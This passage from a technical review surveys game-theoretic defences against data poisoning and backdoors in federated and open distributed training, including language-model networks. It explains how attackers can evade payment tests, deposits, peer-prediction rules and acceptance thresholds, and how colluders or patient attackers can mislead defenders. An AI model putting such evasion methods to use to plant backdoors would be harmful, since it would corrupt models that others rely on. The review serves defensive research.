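"None" means that the attack is profitable even if the attacker places no value on the harm, because the expected wage exceeds the cost. The corrected condition still holds for crude label flipping, which the test almost always catches, unless the attacker values the harm very highly.

The payment scheme fails for a well-made backdoor, which passes as often as an honest update. The limit on V is then zero, and the server pays the attacker for planting the backdoor. Raising the pay R doesn't help, and neither does charging a fine F for each failed update. With the fine, the limit becomes (R + F)(P_h − P_m)/P_m, which is still zero when the chances of passing, P_h for an honest update and P_m for a malicious one, are equal. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

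A weaker version of label flipping may also pass. A model that classifies 97% of digits correctly usually has a loss far below the threshold of 2.5, so late in training an attacker can do noticeable damage and still get paid. Lowering the threshold as the model improves would limit this damage, but the server would reject more honest participants with unusual data.

### Charging competitors for unusual updates

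Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, include the value of harm from the start. Their participants are firms that compete for customers, so each wants a good model for itself and bad ones for its rivals. In the simplest version, N firms each estimate the same average from their own data, and the server averages their reports. A firm's payoff is

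(average squared error of its rivals) − λ × (its own squared error)

where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy. A firm that adds random noise to its report makes its rivals less accurate. It can subtract that noise from the average it receives, so its own estimate does not suffer. Every firm therefore wants to add more and more noise, and the shared average becomes useless.

In Dorner and colleagues' scheme, each firm pays w times the squared distance between its report and the average of all reports. The server divides each firm's payment equally among the other firms and so breaks even.

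Suppose there are ten firms and one adds noise with an average square of 100. The effects are:

- The shared average moves by a tenth of the noise, which raises each rival's squared error by 100/10² = 1. This is the firm's gain.
- The firm's own report moves away from the average by nine-tenths of the noise, which adds 81w to its penalty.
- Each rival is also further from the average, and the firm's share of the rivals' extra penalties is 1w.

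The firm gains 1 and pays a net 80w, so honesty is best if w is more than 1/80. For N firms, the condition is w > 1/((N − 1)² − 1). With 100 firms, a weight of about 1/9,800 is enough, because one firm's noise shifts its own report by almost the full amount while hardly changing the average. If a firm valued its rivals' errors v times as much, the weight would have to be v times as large.

When all the firms are honest, each one's expected net payment is zero, and joining is better than working alone if λ > N/(N − 1)², a threshold of about 0.12 for ten firms. The payment rule therefore meets both conditions without any trusted data, provided the firms' data comes from similar sources.

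The server can also punish firms without using money, by sending a noisier average to those with suspicious reports. Dorner and colleagues found a mistake in their original proof of this result while using a language model to translate the paper into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They had overlooked that a firm that ignores the server's average loses nothing when it gets noisier, so the firm can add unlimited noise to its own reports. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm gives the server's average at least some weight.

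For training over many rounds, they prove that a large enough penalty keeps the noise any firm wants to add below any chosen limit, whatever the other firms do. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so they also ran two experiments. One trained a model to classify images of characters from about 3,600 writers, and the other trained one to classify the sentiment of tweets. Three participants sent updates at each step. A third of all participants were allowed to add noise, and their payoff was the model's final loss minus their net penalties.

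With a large enough penalty, these participants did best by adding almost no noise. On the handwriting data, a noise level of 9 raised the loss by 0.042, and a penalty weight of 0.00005 was enough to make adding that much noise unprofitable. Even at four times that weight, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 over the whole training run. Deterrence cost honest participants more on the Twitter data. A noise level of 5 raised the loss by 0.079, and at the largest weight tested, 10% of honest participants paid more than about 0.034.

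Combining updates with a median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but participants could do as much harm as before by adding more. The penalty was therefore still necessary, and it worked with the median too. All of these attacks consisted of random noise, so the experiments do not show that the penalty would deter a carefully designed backdoor.

Dorner and colleagues warn against large penalties. Payments average out to zero across honest participants, but one with unusual data may still lose a lot of money. A participant that expects this may stay away, and the model then loses the data it most needs to work for everyone. They recommend keeping the penalty weight as low as possible and using the scheme only with firms, not individuals.

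They also warn that a large group of colluding participants can move the average towards its own reports and so reduce its penalties. For example, if one firm out of ten shifts its report by b, it pays a net 0.80wb². If three firms make the same shift, each pays 0.31wb². If five collude, they pay nothing on balance, and if six collude, the four honest firms pay them.

### Paying for agreement

A server without trusted data can also pay participants for agreeing with one another, a method known as peer prediction. The difficulty is that participants can agree without doing any work, for example by all giving the same answer to every question. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, use a rule (KFCA) that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

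score = (1 if two participants agree on the same question, otherwise 0) − (1 if their answers to two different questions match, otherwise 0)

The answers can be the labels that participants assign to a shared public dataset. If there is no such dataset, they can be the signs of the participants' updates, which show whether each update would raise or lower a given weight.

Suppose there are two equally common answers, and each honest participant independently gets 90% of them right. Two honest participants give matching answers 82% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so each earns an average of 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. A participant who always gives the same answer earns an average of 0. One who reverses every answer matches honest participants 18% of the time on the same question and earns an average of −0.32.

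An older rule, Correlated Agreement, estimates from the reports which pairs of answers occur together unusually often, and rewards those pairs. Someone who always reverses the truth can therefore earn as much as someone who always reports it, because their answers are equally predictable. In a test by Witt and colleagues, one participant damaged the model by reversing the signs of its updates and still received full pay under Correlated Agreement. KFCA gave it a lower reward.

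Participants can also fool KFCA if most of them reverse their answers, because they then agree with one another. Witt and colleagues prove that honesty remains the best choice as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious, in a setting with two equally common answers and equally likely errors in both directions. Even with an honest majority, though, honest participants may leave. In the example, if 30% of the possible partners reverse their answers, an honest participant's average score falls from 0.32 to about 0.13. The server would then have to pay 2.5 times as much per point to cover the same costs.

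A model with a backdoor agrees with honest models on ordinary questions, so submitting it earns almost the same pay. Commey and colleagues' test also has this weakness, but its clean examples let the server judge each update even when half the participants are malicious.

Colluding participants can also raise one another's scores directly if payment depends on how they rate each other. *FLAI Protocol* (2026) has participants evaluate their neighbours' updates and confiscates deposits when scores rise together suspiciously. Its defence against poisoning still assumes that the neighbours do not collude.

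### When a deposit deters over many rounds

A negative score is a fine, and the server may be unable to collect it unless the participant has paid a deposit. Let S be the deposit, α the share the server confiscates when it detects cheating, c the chance of a check that would reveal the cheating, and Δ the gain from cheating in one round. The usual condition for deterrence is the earlier one for an attacker who keeps the gain, with αS as the penalty:

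cαS ≥ Δ

If Δ = 1, c = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a deposit of 20 is enough.

In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show that this condition can fail when one deposit covers many rounds. They study verified inference rather than training. A customer pays a provider to answer queries with an agreed model, but the provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. A verifier detects the substitution by repeating some of the queries.

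In the example, the first detection cuts the deposit from 20 to 10. The expected loss per round then falls from 1 to 0.5, but the provider still gains 1 each time it cheats. With the same discount of 0.9 as for bans, a provider who cheats in every round gains about 3.1 more in total than an honest one. With a discount of d, deterrence requires at least

cαS ≥ Δ(1 + dcα/(1 − d))

The minimum deposit is then 29 when d = 0.9 and 119 when d = 0.99. Providers who expect to stay longest therefore need the largest deposits, although they have the most to lose from a ban. Shang and colleagues estimate that three existing inference systems pass the one-round test but would still let a cheat earn about 1.5–8% more than an honest provider.

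Confiscating the whole deposit at the first detection solves the problem, because the provider has to leave. But an honest provider then loses its whole deposit after a single mistaken check. A smaller deposit limits this loss, since taking all of a deposit of 10 costs the provider the same as taking half of a deposit of 20. The developer could also require the provider to top the deposit back up to its full size after each detection. Expelling providers whose deposits fall below a minimum makes little difference in the systems that Shang and colleagues studied, because it takes many detections for a deposit to fall that far.

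Their own solution combines changing checks with a longer period of risk:

- The chance of a check rises when a provider's outputs, response times or other signs look suspicious.
- The share of the deposit at risk rises with the evidence of cheating in the provider's public record.
- After a provider asks to withdraw, the system releases the deposit gradually and can still confiscate the rest. A provider therefore can't cheat heavily and leave at once with all its money.

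They prove that this deters providers who cheat at a constant rate above some minimum, if the providers value future income enough. The simulations were less conclusive. When the system confiscated at least 20% of the deposit for each detection, cheating and then leaving earned about 1% less than honesty, a difference within the margin of error. Cheating at the most profitable constant rate still earned about 3% more than honesty. Raising the minimum confiscation to 30% removed that gain.

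Delaying the release of deposits would be useful in training because a backdoor may go undetected for months. A developer could hold deposits until it had tested the finished model. *DICE* (2026), a design for customising models on a decentralised network, already delays release for participants who check others' work. It locks their deposits and rewards until they have completed a set number of further checks without being caught cheating.

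The changing checks are harder to transfer, because nobody can repeat a calculation on private data such as hospital records. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) also proves that participants who coordinate can escape automatic confiscation.

### What open training networks use

Several networks now let strangers contribute to training for pay. The leading example controls contributors mostly by reducing their pay and leaving out their updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its payment system, Gauntlet, which was first used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could register, and the network paid contributors in tokens with monetary value.

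Gauntlet's validators measure how much each update they examine lowers the model's loss, so a contributor who returns the current model unchanged earns no credit for improvement. They also assign each contributor some data to train on. If the update doesn't lower the loss more on that data than on random data, the contributor has probably copied someone else's work, and its score falls. Each failure of a basic check, such as missing the deadline for sending an update, multiplies part of the score by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut that part by about three-quarters.

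Pay depends on the square of the score, which discourages contributors from splitting their computers among many accounts. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, one account with ten machines would earn ten times as much as ten accounts with one machine each combined. In each round of the first run, only the 15 highest-scoring contributors could influence the model. Validators had to put up deposits, but contributors did not.

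The system later supported the training of a much larger model, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. The network therefore produced a capable model despite open participation, though a high score does not rule out a backdoor. The Gauntlet paper acknowledges that the system may miss some malicious contributors, and that one bad update can get through before the sender's score falls. The network limits the size of each update to reduce the damage.

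Future pay deters cheating only if contributors expect to receive it, so they also have to trust whoever controls the payments. In April 2026 Covenant AI, which had trained the model on the Bittensor blockchain network, announced that it would leave the network. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), the company accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its token payments, and Steeves replied that he had no power to do so.

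*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an open network for reinforcement learning, in which participants generate answers that the developer uses for training. Validators check random batches, reward valid ones and penalise invalid ones. They can check a batch up to 100 times faster than a participant can generate it, and participants don't know which batches the validators will check.

Deposits from the people who do the training are more common in proposals. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a participant loses half of its deposit if its update fails a cryptographic proof, and gains 5% for each accepted update. Participants with larger deposits have more influence on the model. In a simulation with faulty participants, this gave 97% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 91% when all updates counted equally. But if the 5% compounds, 15 accepted updates make up for one failure, so a participant that cheats occasionally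 could keep its influence.

In *PoGO*, Orlicki (2025) proposes that a trainer lose part of its deposit unless verifiers holding at least two-thirds of all deposits approve its update. The verifiers check that the update lowers the model's loss on a small random sample. Under this rule, a group holding just over a third of the deposits could get an honest trainer fined by withholding approval. The same could happen by accident if too many verifiers were offline.

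## Using the attacker's wish to be accepted

The payment schemes described so far reject or fine individual participants. A server can instead pay nobody unless all the reports roughly agree. An attacker who wants the pay, or wants its false report to have any effect, then has to keep that report close to the honest ones. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) is a tutorial on this idea. In coding theory, which studies how to recover data from copies that may contain errors, simple repetition guarantees recovery only if honest copies outnumber corrupted ones. The game of coding can produce a usable answer even when only one participant is honest.

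The game is intended for a blockchain network that pays strangers to do calculations. A network can catch cheats by repeating their calculations, as in the system of Gorbunov and colleagues, but only if honest machines get exactly the same answer. Many machine-learning calculations involve rounding or random sampling, so honest answers differ slightly. The collector therefore only requires the answers to be close.

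### The acceptance rule and the payoffs

A data collector wants to know a number u that it cannot calculate itself, so it gives the task to several participants, called nodes. Each honest node reports u plus a random error between −Δ and Δ. The attacker knows u exactly and can add any error it likes, but it cannot see the honest nodes' errors. The collector knows Δ but does not know which nodes are honest. Three quantities describe what happens:

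- **Acceptance threshold (η):** the collector accepts the reports if the largest and smallest differ by at most ηΔ, and otherwise rejects them all. Two honest reports can differ by 2Δ, so η is at least 2.
- **Acceptance probability (PA):** the chance that the reports pass this test.
- **Error given acceptance (MSE):** the collector's estimate is the midpoint between the largest and smallest reports. The MSE is the average squared distance between this estimate and u, counting only accepted rounds.

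The collector and the attacker both gain utility as the probability of acceptance (PA) rises, so the game is not zero-sum, even though a higher mean squared error (MSE) hurts the collector and benefits the attacker. The collector moves first, because its rule is a public program on the blockchain that the attacker can read.

### Finding the equilibrium

The attacker can choose from infinitely many distributions of errors, but only PA and MSE matter to either side. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues use this to solve the game in three steps:

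1. For each threshold η and acceptance probability α, find the largest error that the attacker can cause while the collector still accepts with probability α. Call this c_η(α).
2. Let the attacker choose the point it likes best on this curve.
3. Compare the thresholds by the points the attacker would choose, and pick the one that is best for the collector. If the attacker is indifferent between several points, assume it picks the worst one for the collector.

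The curve in step 1 does not depend on what either side wants. An attacker who caused less error than the curve allows would do less harm without being any more likely to be accepted.

With one honest node, one attacker and honest errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the calculation is short. Suppose the attacker reports u + z and the honest node reports u + x. The collector accepts if z − x is at most η, and its estimate is then off by (x + z)/2. A larger z increases this error, but fewer values of x pass the test. The acceptance probability is α = (η + 1 − z)/2, and averaging the squared error over the values of x that pass gives

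c_η(α) = ((η + 2)² − 6(η + 2)α + (28/3)α²)/4

The attacker adds or subtracts z at random, so the collector cannot correct for the direction. If the threshold is strict and α is close to 1, the attacker can do slightly better by mixing two distances, but this does not affect the examples below.

### Why the collector may tolerate more error

In the tutorial's first example, the utilities are:

- attacker: log MSE + ¾ log PA
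- collector: −MSE + 25 × PA

A collector who expected only honest nodes would set the threshold at 2. The table compares this with the equilibrium threshold of 6.75.

| Threshold | Attacker's distance from the truth | PA | MSE | Collector's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 0.37 | 2.10 | −2.10 + 25 × 0.37 = 7.15 |
| 6.75 | 6.14 | 0.807 | 10.07 | −10.07 + 25 × 0.807 ≈ 10.1 |

At the strict threshold, the attacker still reports a value further from the truth than any honest node would, and the collector rejects 63% of rounds. At a threshold of 6.75, the squared error is higher by about 8, but the extra acceptance is worth 25 × 0.437 ≈ 10.9 to the collector. The attacker's utility also rises, from about 0 to 2.1.

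The formula for c_η shows why the best threshold lies between the extremes. An attacker with these preferences chooses a PA of about 0.092(η + 2), which gives an MSE of about 0.132(η + 2)². Since the MSE grows with the square of η + 2 and the PA only in proportion to it, loosening the threshold eventually harms the collector more through added error than it helps through higher acceptance.

The result depends heavily on the weight of 25 the collector gives acceptance. At a weight of 18, the order reverses, with the strict threshold scoring 4.56 and the looser one 4.46, although a threshold of about 4.3 beats both. Below a weight of about 11, the strict threshold is the best of all. A developer therefore has to decide how bad a rejected round is. An MSE of 10.07 means that accepted answers are typically off by about 3.2, more than three times the largest honest error, and accepting them is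 no better than rejecting them if errors that large make them useless.

Rejection also costs the honest node its pay, much like a false accusation. With the earlier pay of 10 for work that costs 2, the honest node gains an average of 6.1 a round at the looser threshold but only 1.7 at the strict one. If the work cost 4, the strict threshold would drive honest nodes away. The collector's utility does not include these effects on honest nodes.

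In the second example, the attacker cares a third as much about acceptance, and the collector's utility is PA/√MSE. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report an equilibrium threshold of 3.75, with a PA of 0.214 and an MSE of 6.52. But by the formula above, PA and √MSE both grow in proportion to η + 2 here, so the choice of 3.75 is arbitrary because every threshold they consider gives the collector the same utility of about 0.084.

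### Why false identities do not help

Probation and deposits make new identities harder to establish. The game of coding instead makes extra identities useless for distorting the estimate. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, proves this for one honest node, showing that the best threshold and both sides' equilibrium utilities are the same for any number of attacking nodes.

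Suppose the truth is 0, the honest node reports 0.2 and the attacker reports 6.1. The midpoint of the two reports is 3.15. If the attacker instead runs nine nodes that all report 6.1, the largest and smallest reports are the same, so the midpoint is still 3.15. If one of the nine reports −0.5, the attacker controls both extremes, but the midpoint falls to 2.8, which is closer to the truth. The attacker does best by controlling one extreme and leaving the other to the honest node, which takes only one node.

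The proof generalises this example. It first sets aside attacks in which the attacker's own reports are too far apart, because the collector always rejects them. It then replaces all the attacker's reports with copies of the one furthest from the truth. The collector accepts in the same cases as before, and the error is at least as large. The copies are redundant, so a single attacking node can do equally well.

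Other ways of combining the reports lack this property. In the example, nine attacking nodes would pull the average of all the reports to 5.5 and the median to 6.1. Both are usually safer when most participants are honest, but they reward an attacker who can create a majority.

The theorem covers influence over the estimate but not payment. If the collector pays every node in an accepted round, an attacker with nine accounts collects nine payments. The extra payments might make the attacker more careful to stay within the threshold, but they would also raise the collector's costs.

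One honest node is enough to limit the error because its report always falls within the range of the reports. An accepted midpoint is therefore within ηΔ/2 of the honest report and within (η/2 + 1)Δ of the truth. With Δ = 1, the error cannot exceed 2 at the strict threshold of η = 2, or about 4.4 at η = 6.75. The attacker's motives do not change this limit. They affect only how large the error is within it and how often the collector gets an answer.

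Additional honest nodes can make the collector worse off. The tutorial's collector sets its threshold as if only one node were honest, while the attacker knows the true number and adjusts. With the attacker from the second example and a threshold of 2, increasing the number of honest nodes from one to ten lowers the MSE from 3.2 to 0.8, but it also lowers PA from 0.15 to less than 0.005 and the collector's utility from 0.084 to 0.005. PA falls because each extra honest report may lie too far from the attacker's, and this attacker cares too little about rejection to move much closer. At a threshold of 3.75, the same change raises the collector's utility to about 0.135. A developer should therefore test a threshold against several possible numbers of honest nodes. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave open which utility functions guarantee that more honest nodes never lower the collector's utility.

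### Learning what the attacker wants

Step 2 of the solution requires the collector to know the attacker's utility, which is unrealistic. The collector also cannot find the best threshold by testing several, because it does not know u and so cannot measure the error. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) solves this problem with the curve c_η. The collector counts how often it accepts at a given threshold and reads the error from the curve. For example, if it accepts 37% of rounds at a threshold of 2, the curve gives an MSE of 2.10. Since the curve shows the largest possible error at each acceptance probability, a less skilful attacker would cause less error than the collector infers.

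Their algorithm tries a grid of evenly spaced thresholds, each for the same number of rounds, and then commits to the one with the highest estimated utility. With probability at least 1 − δ, the utility of the chosen threshold is within λ of the best possible. The number of thresholds grows as 1/λ, and the number of rounds for each grows roughly as 1/λ², so halving λ takes about eight times as many rounds. A faster version drops thresholds as soon as they look clearly worse than the best so far.

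This guarantee covers only the final threshold, although the collector also has to live with the results of every round it spends learning. Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning from Acceptance*, therefore study regret, the total utility the collector loses compared with using the best fixed threshold from the start. Their algorithm gives each threshold it has tried an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty, which shrinks with use. It plays the threshold with the highest estimate plus twice the margin, and adds a new one only when the margins leave part of the range uncovered. Over T rounds, the regret is at most a constant times

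(C ℓ² ln² T)^(1/(d+2)) × T^((d+1)/(d+2))

Here ℓ, which is at least 1, limits how much a mistake about the acceptance rate can distort the estimated utility. C and d measure how many nearly optimal thresholds the algorithm must distinguish. When utility changes smoothly with the threshold, d is at most 1 and regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3). If utility has a single rounded peak, as in the tutorial's first example, d is 1/2 and the rate is about T^(3/5). In both cases, average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

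Akbari Nodehi and colleagues compared the two algorithms over 100,000 simulated rounds with thresholds from 2 to 30. The new algorithm had a total regret of 8,853, against 14,059 for the older one. The reported settings and totals fit a utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the older algorithm accumulated about 13,250 of its regret during its 45,920 rounds of exploration, then settled on a threshold that added only about 0.015 per round. If it had explored for 14,000 rounds and still chosen that threshold, its total regret would have been about 5,300, lower than the new algorithm's. The new algorithm's real advantage is that nobody has to guess in advance how long to explore.

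Both algorithms assume a myopic attacker, who does what is best for it in the current round. A patient attacker could mislead the collector. In the tutorial's first example, it could send wild reports whenever the threshold was strict, so that the collector accepted only 5% of those rounds. The collector would infer an MSE of 3.7 and a utility of about −2.5 instead of 7.15, and would avoid strict thresholds in future. The attacker would give up some utility now for more freedom later. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe defence against such an attacker as an open problem.

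### From one number to a trained model

The original game estimates a single number, whereas a training update may contain millions. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the solution to lists of numbers, such as gradients, for one honest node and one attacker. The collector accepts the two lists if the distance between them is at most ηΔ, and then averages them.

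*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to model training. At each step, the nodes report the gradient, and the collector updates the model only if it accepts the reports. A fixed threshold works poorly because a loose one gives fast early progress but lets the attacker's errors prevent later improvement, while a strict one eventually gives a better model but wastes many early rounds. VISTA starts with a loose threshold and tightens it as the gradient shrinks, keeping the expected squared error proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Once it reaches the strictest threshold, it also takes smaller and smaller steps.

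Akbari Nodehi and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits, and ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. VISTA achieved a lower training loss than the fixed thresholds on both. The researchers also prove that VISTA converges at about the same rate as ordinary training, although the proof assumes that the collector knows the true size of the gradient. In the experiments, the collector estimated this size from earlier accepted reports. Each experiment had only two nodes, and the collector already knew how the attacker would respond to each threshold.

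VISTA also assumes that the attacker's errors average out to zero. A myopic attacker has no reason to prefer one direction, but one planting a backdoor would push the model the same way in every round. Over 100 accepted rounds, random errors of size 1 add up to a shift of about 10, while errors in a constant direction add up to 100.

Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, prove that an attacker gains nothing by tailoring its error to the true value, for any number of nodes and for lists of any length. Acceptance and the size of the error depend only on the errors in the reports, so the attacker can get the same PA and MSE by mixing its tailored errors in the right proportions and ignoring the true value. This result applies to an attacker who cares only about the size of the error. It does not help against a backdoor, because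 the MSE does not distinguish a carefully aimed error from a random one of the same size.

### Honest differences and pure disruption

All these versions assume that honest errors never exceed a known limit. If the true limit were twice what the collector believed, two honest nodes with uniformly distributed errors would fail the strict test a quarter of the time, even without an attacker. In federated learning, honest updates can differ greatly, and a threshold loose enough to accept them all would also let an attacker's updates deviate greatly. The game suits nodes that perform the same calculation on the same data. Even then, like Gorbunov and colleagues' system, it does not protect against poison already in that data.

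The game also needs an attacker who values acceptance. In the tutorial's third example, the attacker's utility is log MSE + ¼ log(PA + 0.3), so it keeps much of its utility even if the collector never accepts. The collector chooses the strict threshold, the attacker reports a value 3 away from the truth, and PA falls to zero. An attacker who wants only disruption can force rejection at any threshold with a single node, because one distant report causes the collector to reject everyone's. The collector cannot stop this by banning the attacker, because when two nodes disagree it cannot tell which one is lying. If it took a deposit from both after each rejection, the honest node would lose as much as the attacker.

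## Building the response into the training algorithm

Most of the filters, audits and payment rules described so far operate outside the training algorithm. They determine which data or updates are let in, and the model then learns from those in the usual way. A developer can instead build the game into training, so that in every round the algorithm recalculates how much to learn from each participant, given what a strategic attacker would probably send. Published versions range from a short formula for weighting updates to a defence that a second neural network learns in a simulator.

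### Support vector machines that expect an attack

Researchers first built games into classifiers mainly to withstand attacks on a finished model. Dasgupta and Collins compare 20 works in their survey and list only one as dealing with an attack on the training data.

Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *A game-theoretic defense against data poisoning attacks in distributed support vector machines*, applied the idea to a network of sensors. The sensors jointly train a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Each sensor fits a classifier to its own data and exchanges results with its neighbours until they agree, so an attacker who changes the data at one sensor can spread the damage to the others. The game is between a learner trying to minimise classification errors and an attacker trying to cause them. Zhang and Zhu use its Nash equilibrium to predict the outcome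 of training under attack and to design a training algorithm in which a sensor can reject its neighbours' updates.

*Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries* (2017) adds a version of the algorithm that verifies updates and examines which networks are most vulnerable. The learner did better in a balanced network with fewer sensors and more links per sensor, and more training data also helped. A developer can therefore reduce the damage by choosing the network's layout, before any updates have to be verified.

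Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, which makes an equilibrium practical to compute. Neural networks lack this property, so the later methods simplify the game or search for a good defence by trial and error.

### A weight that falls as poison rises

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, present a defence called FedBBA. It gives each participant's update a weight that falls gradually as the update looks more suspicious. This is a graded penalty that the attacker pays in lost influence instead of money. In their model, the weight is proportional to

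R + θ − λρ

where R is the participant's reputation, θ is a constant, ρ is the share of the participant's data that is poisoned, and λ sets how sharply poison lowers the weight. The attacker wants a lot of poison and a high weight, so it maximises the product of the two. Up to a constant, this is

(R + θ)ρ − λρ²

The first term is the benefit of more poison and the second is the cost in lost weight. The best share of poison is

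ρ = (R + θ)/(2λ)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With R = 0.8, θ = 0.4 and λ = 1, the attacker poisons 1.2/2 = 0.6 of its data. The table shows the effect of changing λ.

| λ | Attacker's best share of poison | Attacker's weight (1.2 if honest) | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Above λ = 0.6, doubling λ halves both the best share of poison and the payoff. A worse reputation also lowers both. If R falls to 0.2 while λ stays at 1, the best share falls to 0.3 and the payoff to 0.09.

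No value of λ reduces the payoff to zero, because an attacker who adds only a little poison loses almost no weight. The penalty therefore weakens attacks, but it deters an attacker only if something else also reduces the payoff. If mounting the attack reduced the payoff by 0.2, λ = 2 would deter the attacker and λ = 1 would not.

The model also assumes harm is proportional to ρ, but many backdoors need very little poison, as Lukas and Kerschbaum found on CIFAR-10. If poisoning a tenth of its data were enough, the attacker could stop there and keep a weight of 1.1 out of 1.2.

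Wehbi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but their proof covers only a simplified game in which the attack doesn't change the sum of everyone's weights. The simplification makes little difference. In the example, if 12 of 40 participants attack together and all 40 have the same reputation, the best share of poison is about 0.65 in the full game, compared with 0.6 in the simplified one.

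A more serious problem is that honest participants never look suspicious in the model. Raising λ therefore has no downside for the server, so it always chooses the highest value allowed. Wehbi and colleagues chose 1 as that maximum and say that in practice it should balance detection against false accusations. Developers can't use the game to find that balance, which is their hardest decision.

The server can't observe ρ either. It projects the updates onto a line chosen to make outliers stand out, groups the resulting scores into clusters, and lowers the reputation of participants in suspicious clusters. Nothing guarantees that these scores fall steadily as ρ rises, as the formula assumes. Part of the reputation score is meant to reward consistent updates, but the printed formula uses their variance, so it would reward erratic ones.

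Wehbi and colleagues tested FedBBA on German and Belgian traffic signs. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked 40 of 300 participants, and up to 30% of those taking part were malicious. RDFL and RoPE are earlier defences that exclude or limit unusual updates. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Signs | Plain averaging | RDFL | RoPE | FedBBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
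| One trigger, one target | German | 100% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 10.8% |
| | Belgian | 100% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 1.1% |
| One trigger at several strengths | German | 100% | 67.0% | 76.4% | 5.8% |
| | Belgian | 100% | 56.1% | 49.0% | 4.9% |
| Several triggers needed together | German | 100% | 75.6% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| | Belgian | 100% | 31.9% | 23.8% | 1.8% |

FedBBA's accuracy on ordinary signs was 94.6–98.1%, always within 1.3 points of plain averaging under the same attack. The size of its advantage against the backdoor is less certain than it appears in the table. When Wehbi and colleagues varied the balance between the two parts of the reputation score, the backdoor's success rate on German signs ranged from 16% to 45% with no clear pattern. The setting they chose gave 16% in that test but 10.8% in the main one, although both lasted 100 rounds. The simulated attackers also chose ρ with the formula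 above, so they responded to the simplified game and not to the scores the server used.

### Looking for the trigger in every round

An earlier defence measures suspicion more directly, by testing whether each participant's model contains the backdoor. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, have the server do the following in each round:

1. It averages all the updates, including any poisoned ones, into a temporary model.
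2. It searches for the trigger by looking for a small pattern that makes this model assign almost any image to the same class.
3. It adds the pattern to clean images of its own and shows them to each participant's model. The participant's "genuine score" is the share of these images that its model does not assign to the suspected target class.
4. It discards the temporary model and updates the real one with an average weighted by the scores.

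If a participant's model sends 95% of the marked images to the target class, its score is 0.05, and its update counts for a twentieth as much as an update with a score of 1. The server doesn't need an honest majority, because the backdoor becomes more visible in the temporary model as more participants plant it.

To choose how many backdoored examples to add to each participant's data, the attacker tries different amounts, estimates the score each would receive, and picks the one that maximises p + r, where p is the estimated score and r is the number of added examples as a fraction of the original data. But the backdoor's effect on the shared model depends on something closer to p × r. The sum is about 1 both when the attacker adds no poison (p near 1, r = 0) and when it adds the maximum and loses all influence (p = 0, r = 1), although the product is 0 in both cases.

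Jia and colleagues report that malicious participants' scores in FedGame stayed at almost zero after the first few rounds. The simulated attackers therefore kept sending updates that the server ignored, while an attacker who cared about influence would have tried something subtler. This weakens the evidence that FedGame can withstand strategic attackers.

The filtering itself worked very well. In the main tests, six of ten participants were malicious. The table shows the results for a standard attack that enlarges the poisoned updates, when all participants have similar data. A success rate of about 10% means that the backdoor had no effect, because a clean model also assigns about a tenth of the images to the target class.

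| Method | Accuracy on MNIST | Backdoor success | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 99.0% | 9.7% | 81.1% | 8.4% |
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 100% | 80.5% | 99.8% |
| FLTrust | 97.9% | 16.0% | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| FedGame | 98.5% | 9.7% | 74.8% | 8.9% |

On CIFAR-10, FedGame removed the backdoor, but its accuracy was 6 points lower than that of plain averaging without an attack. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since excluding six participants also excludes their clean data. Jia and colleagues do not report FedGame's accuracy without an attack, which would show how much the defence itself lowers accuracy.

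FedGame also remained effective under harder conditions. On MNIST, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 10% with 80% of participants malicious, while under FLTrust it reached almost 100%. When the attacker optimised the trigger's appearance, the success rate under FedGame rose only to 12.4%. The method also worked when the server's clean images came from a different task, such as clothing images for a model that classifies digits. A server without representative data can therefore use it, which is an advantage over the payment rule that tests updates on correctly labelled examples.

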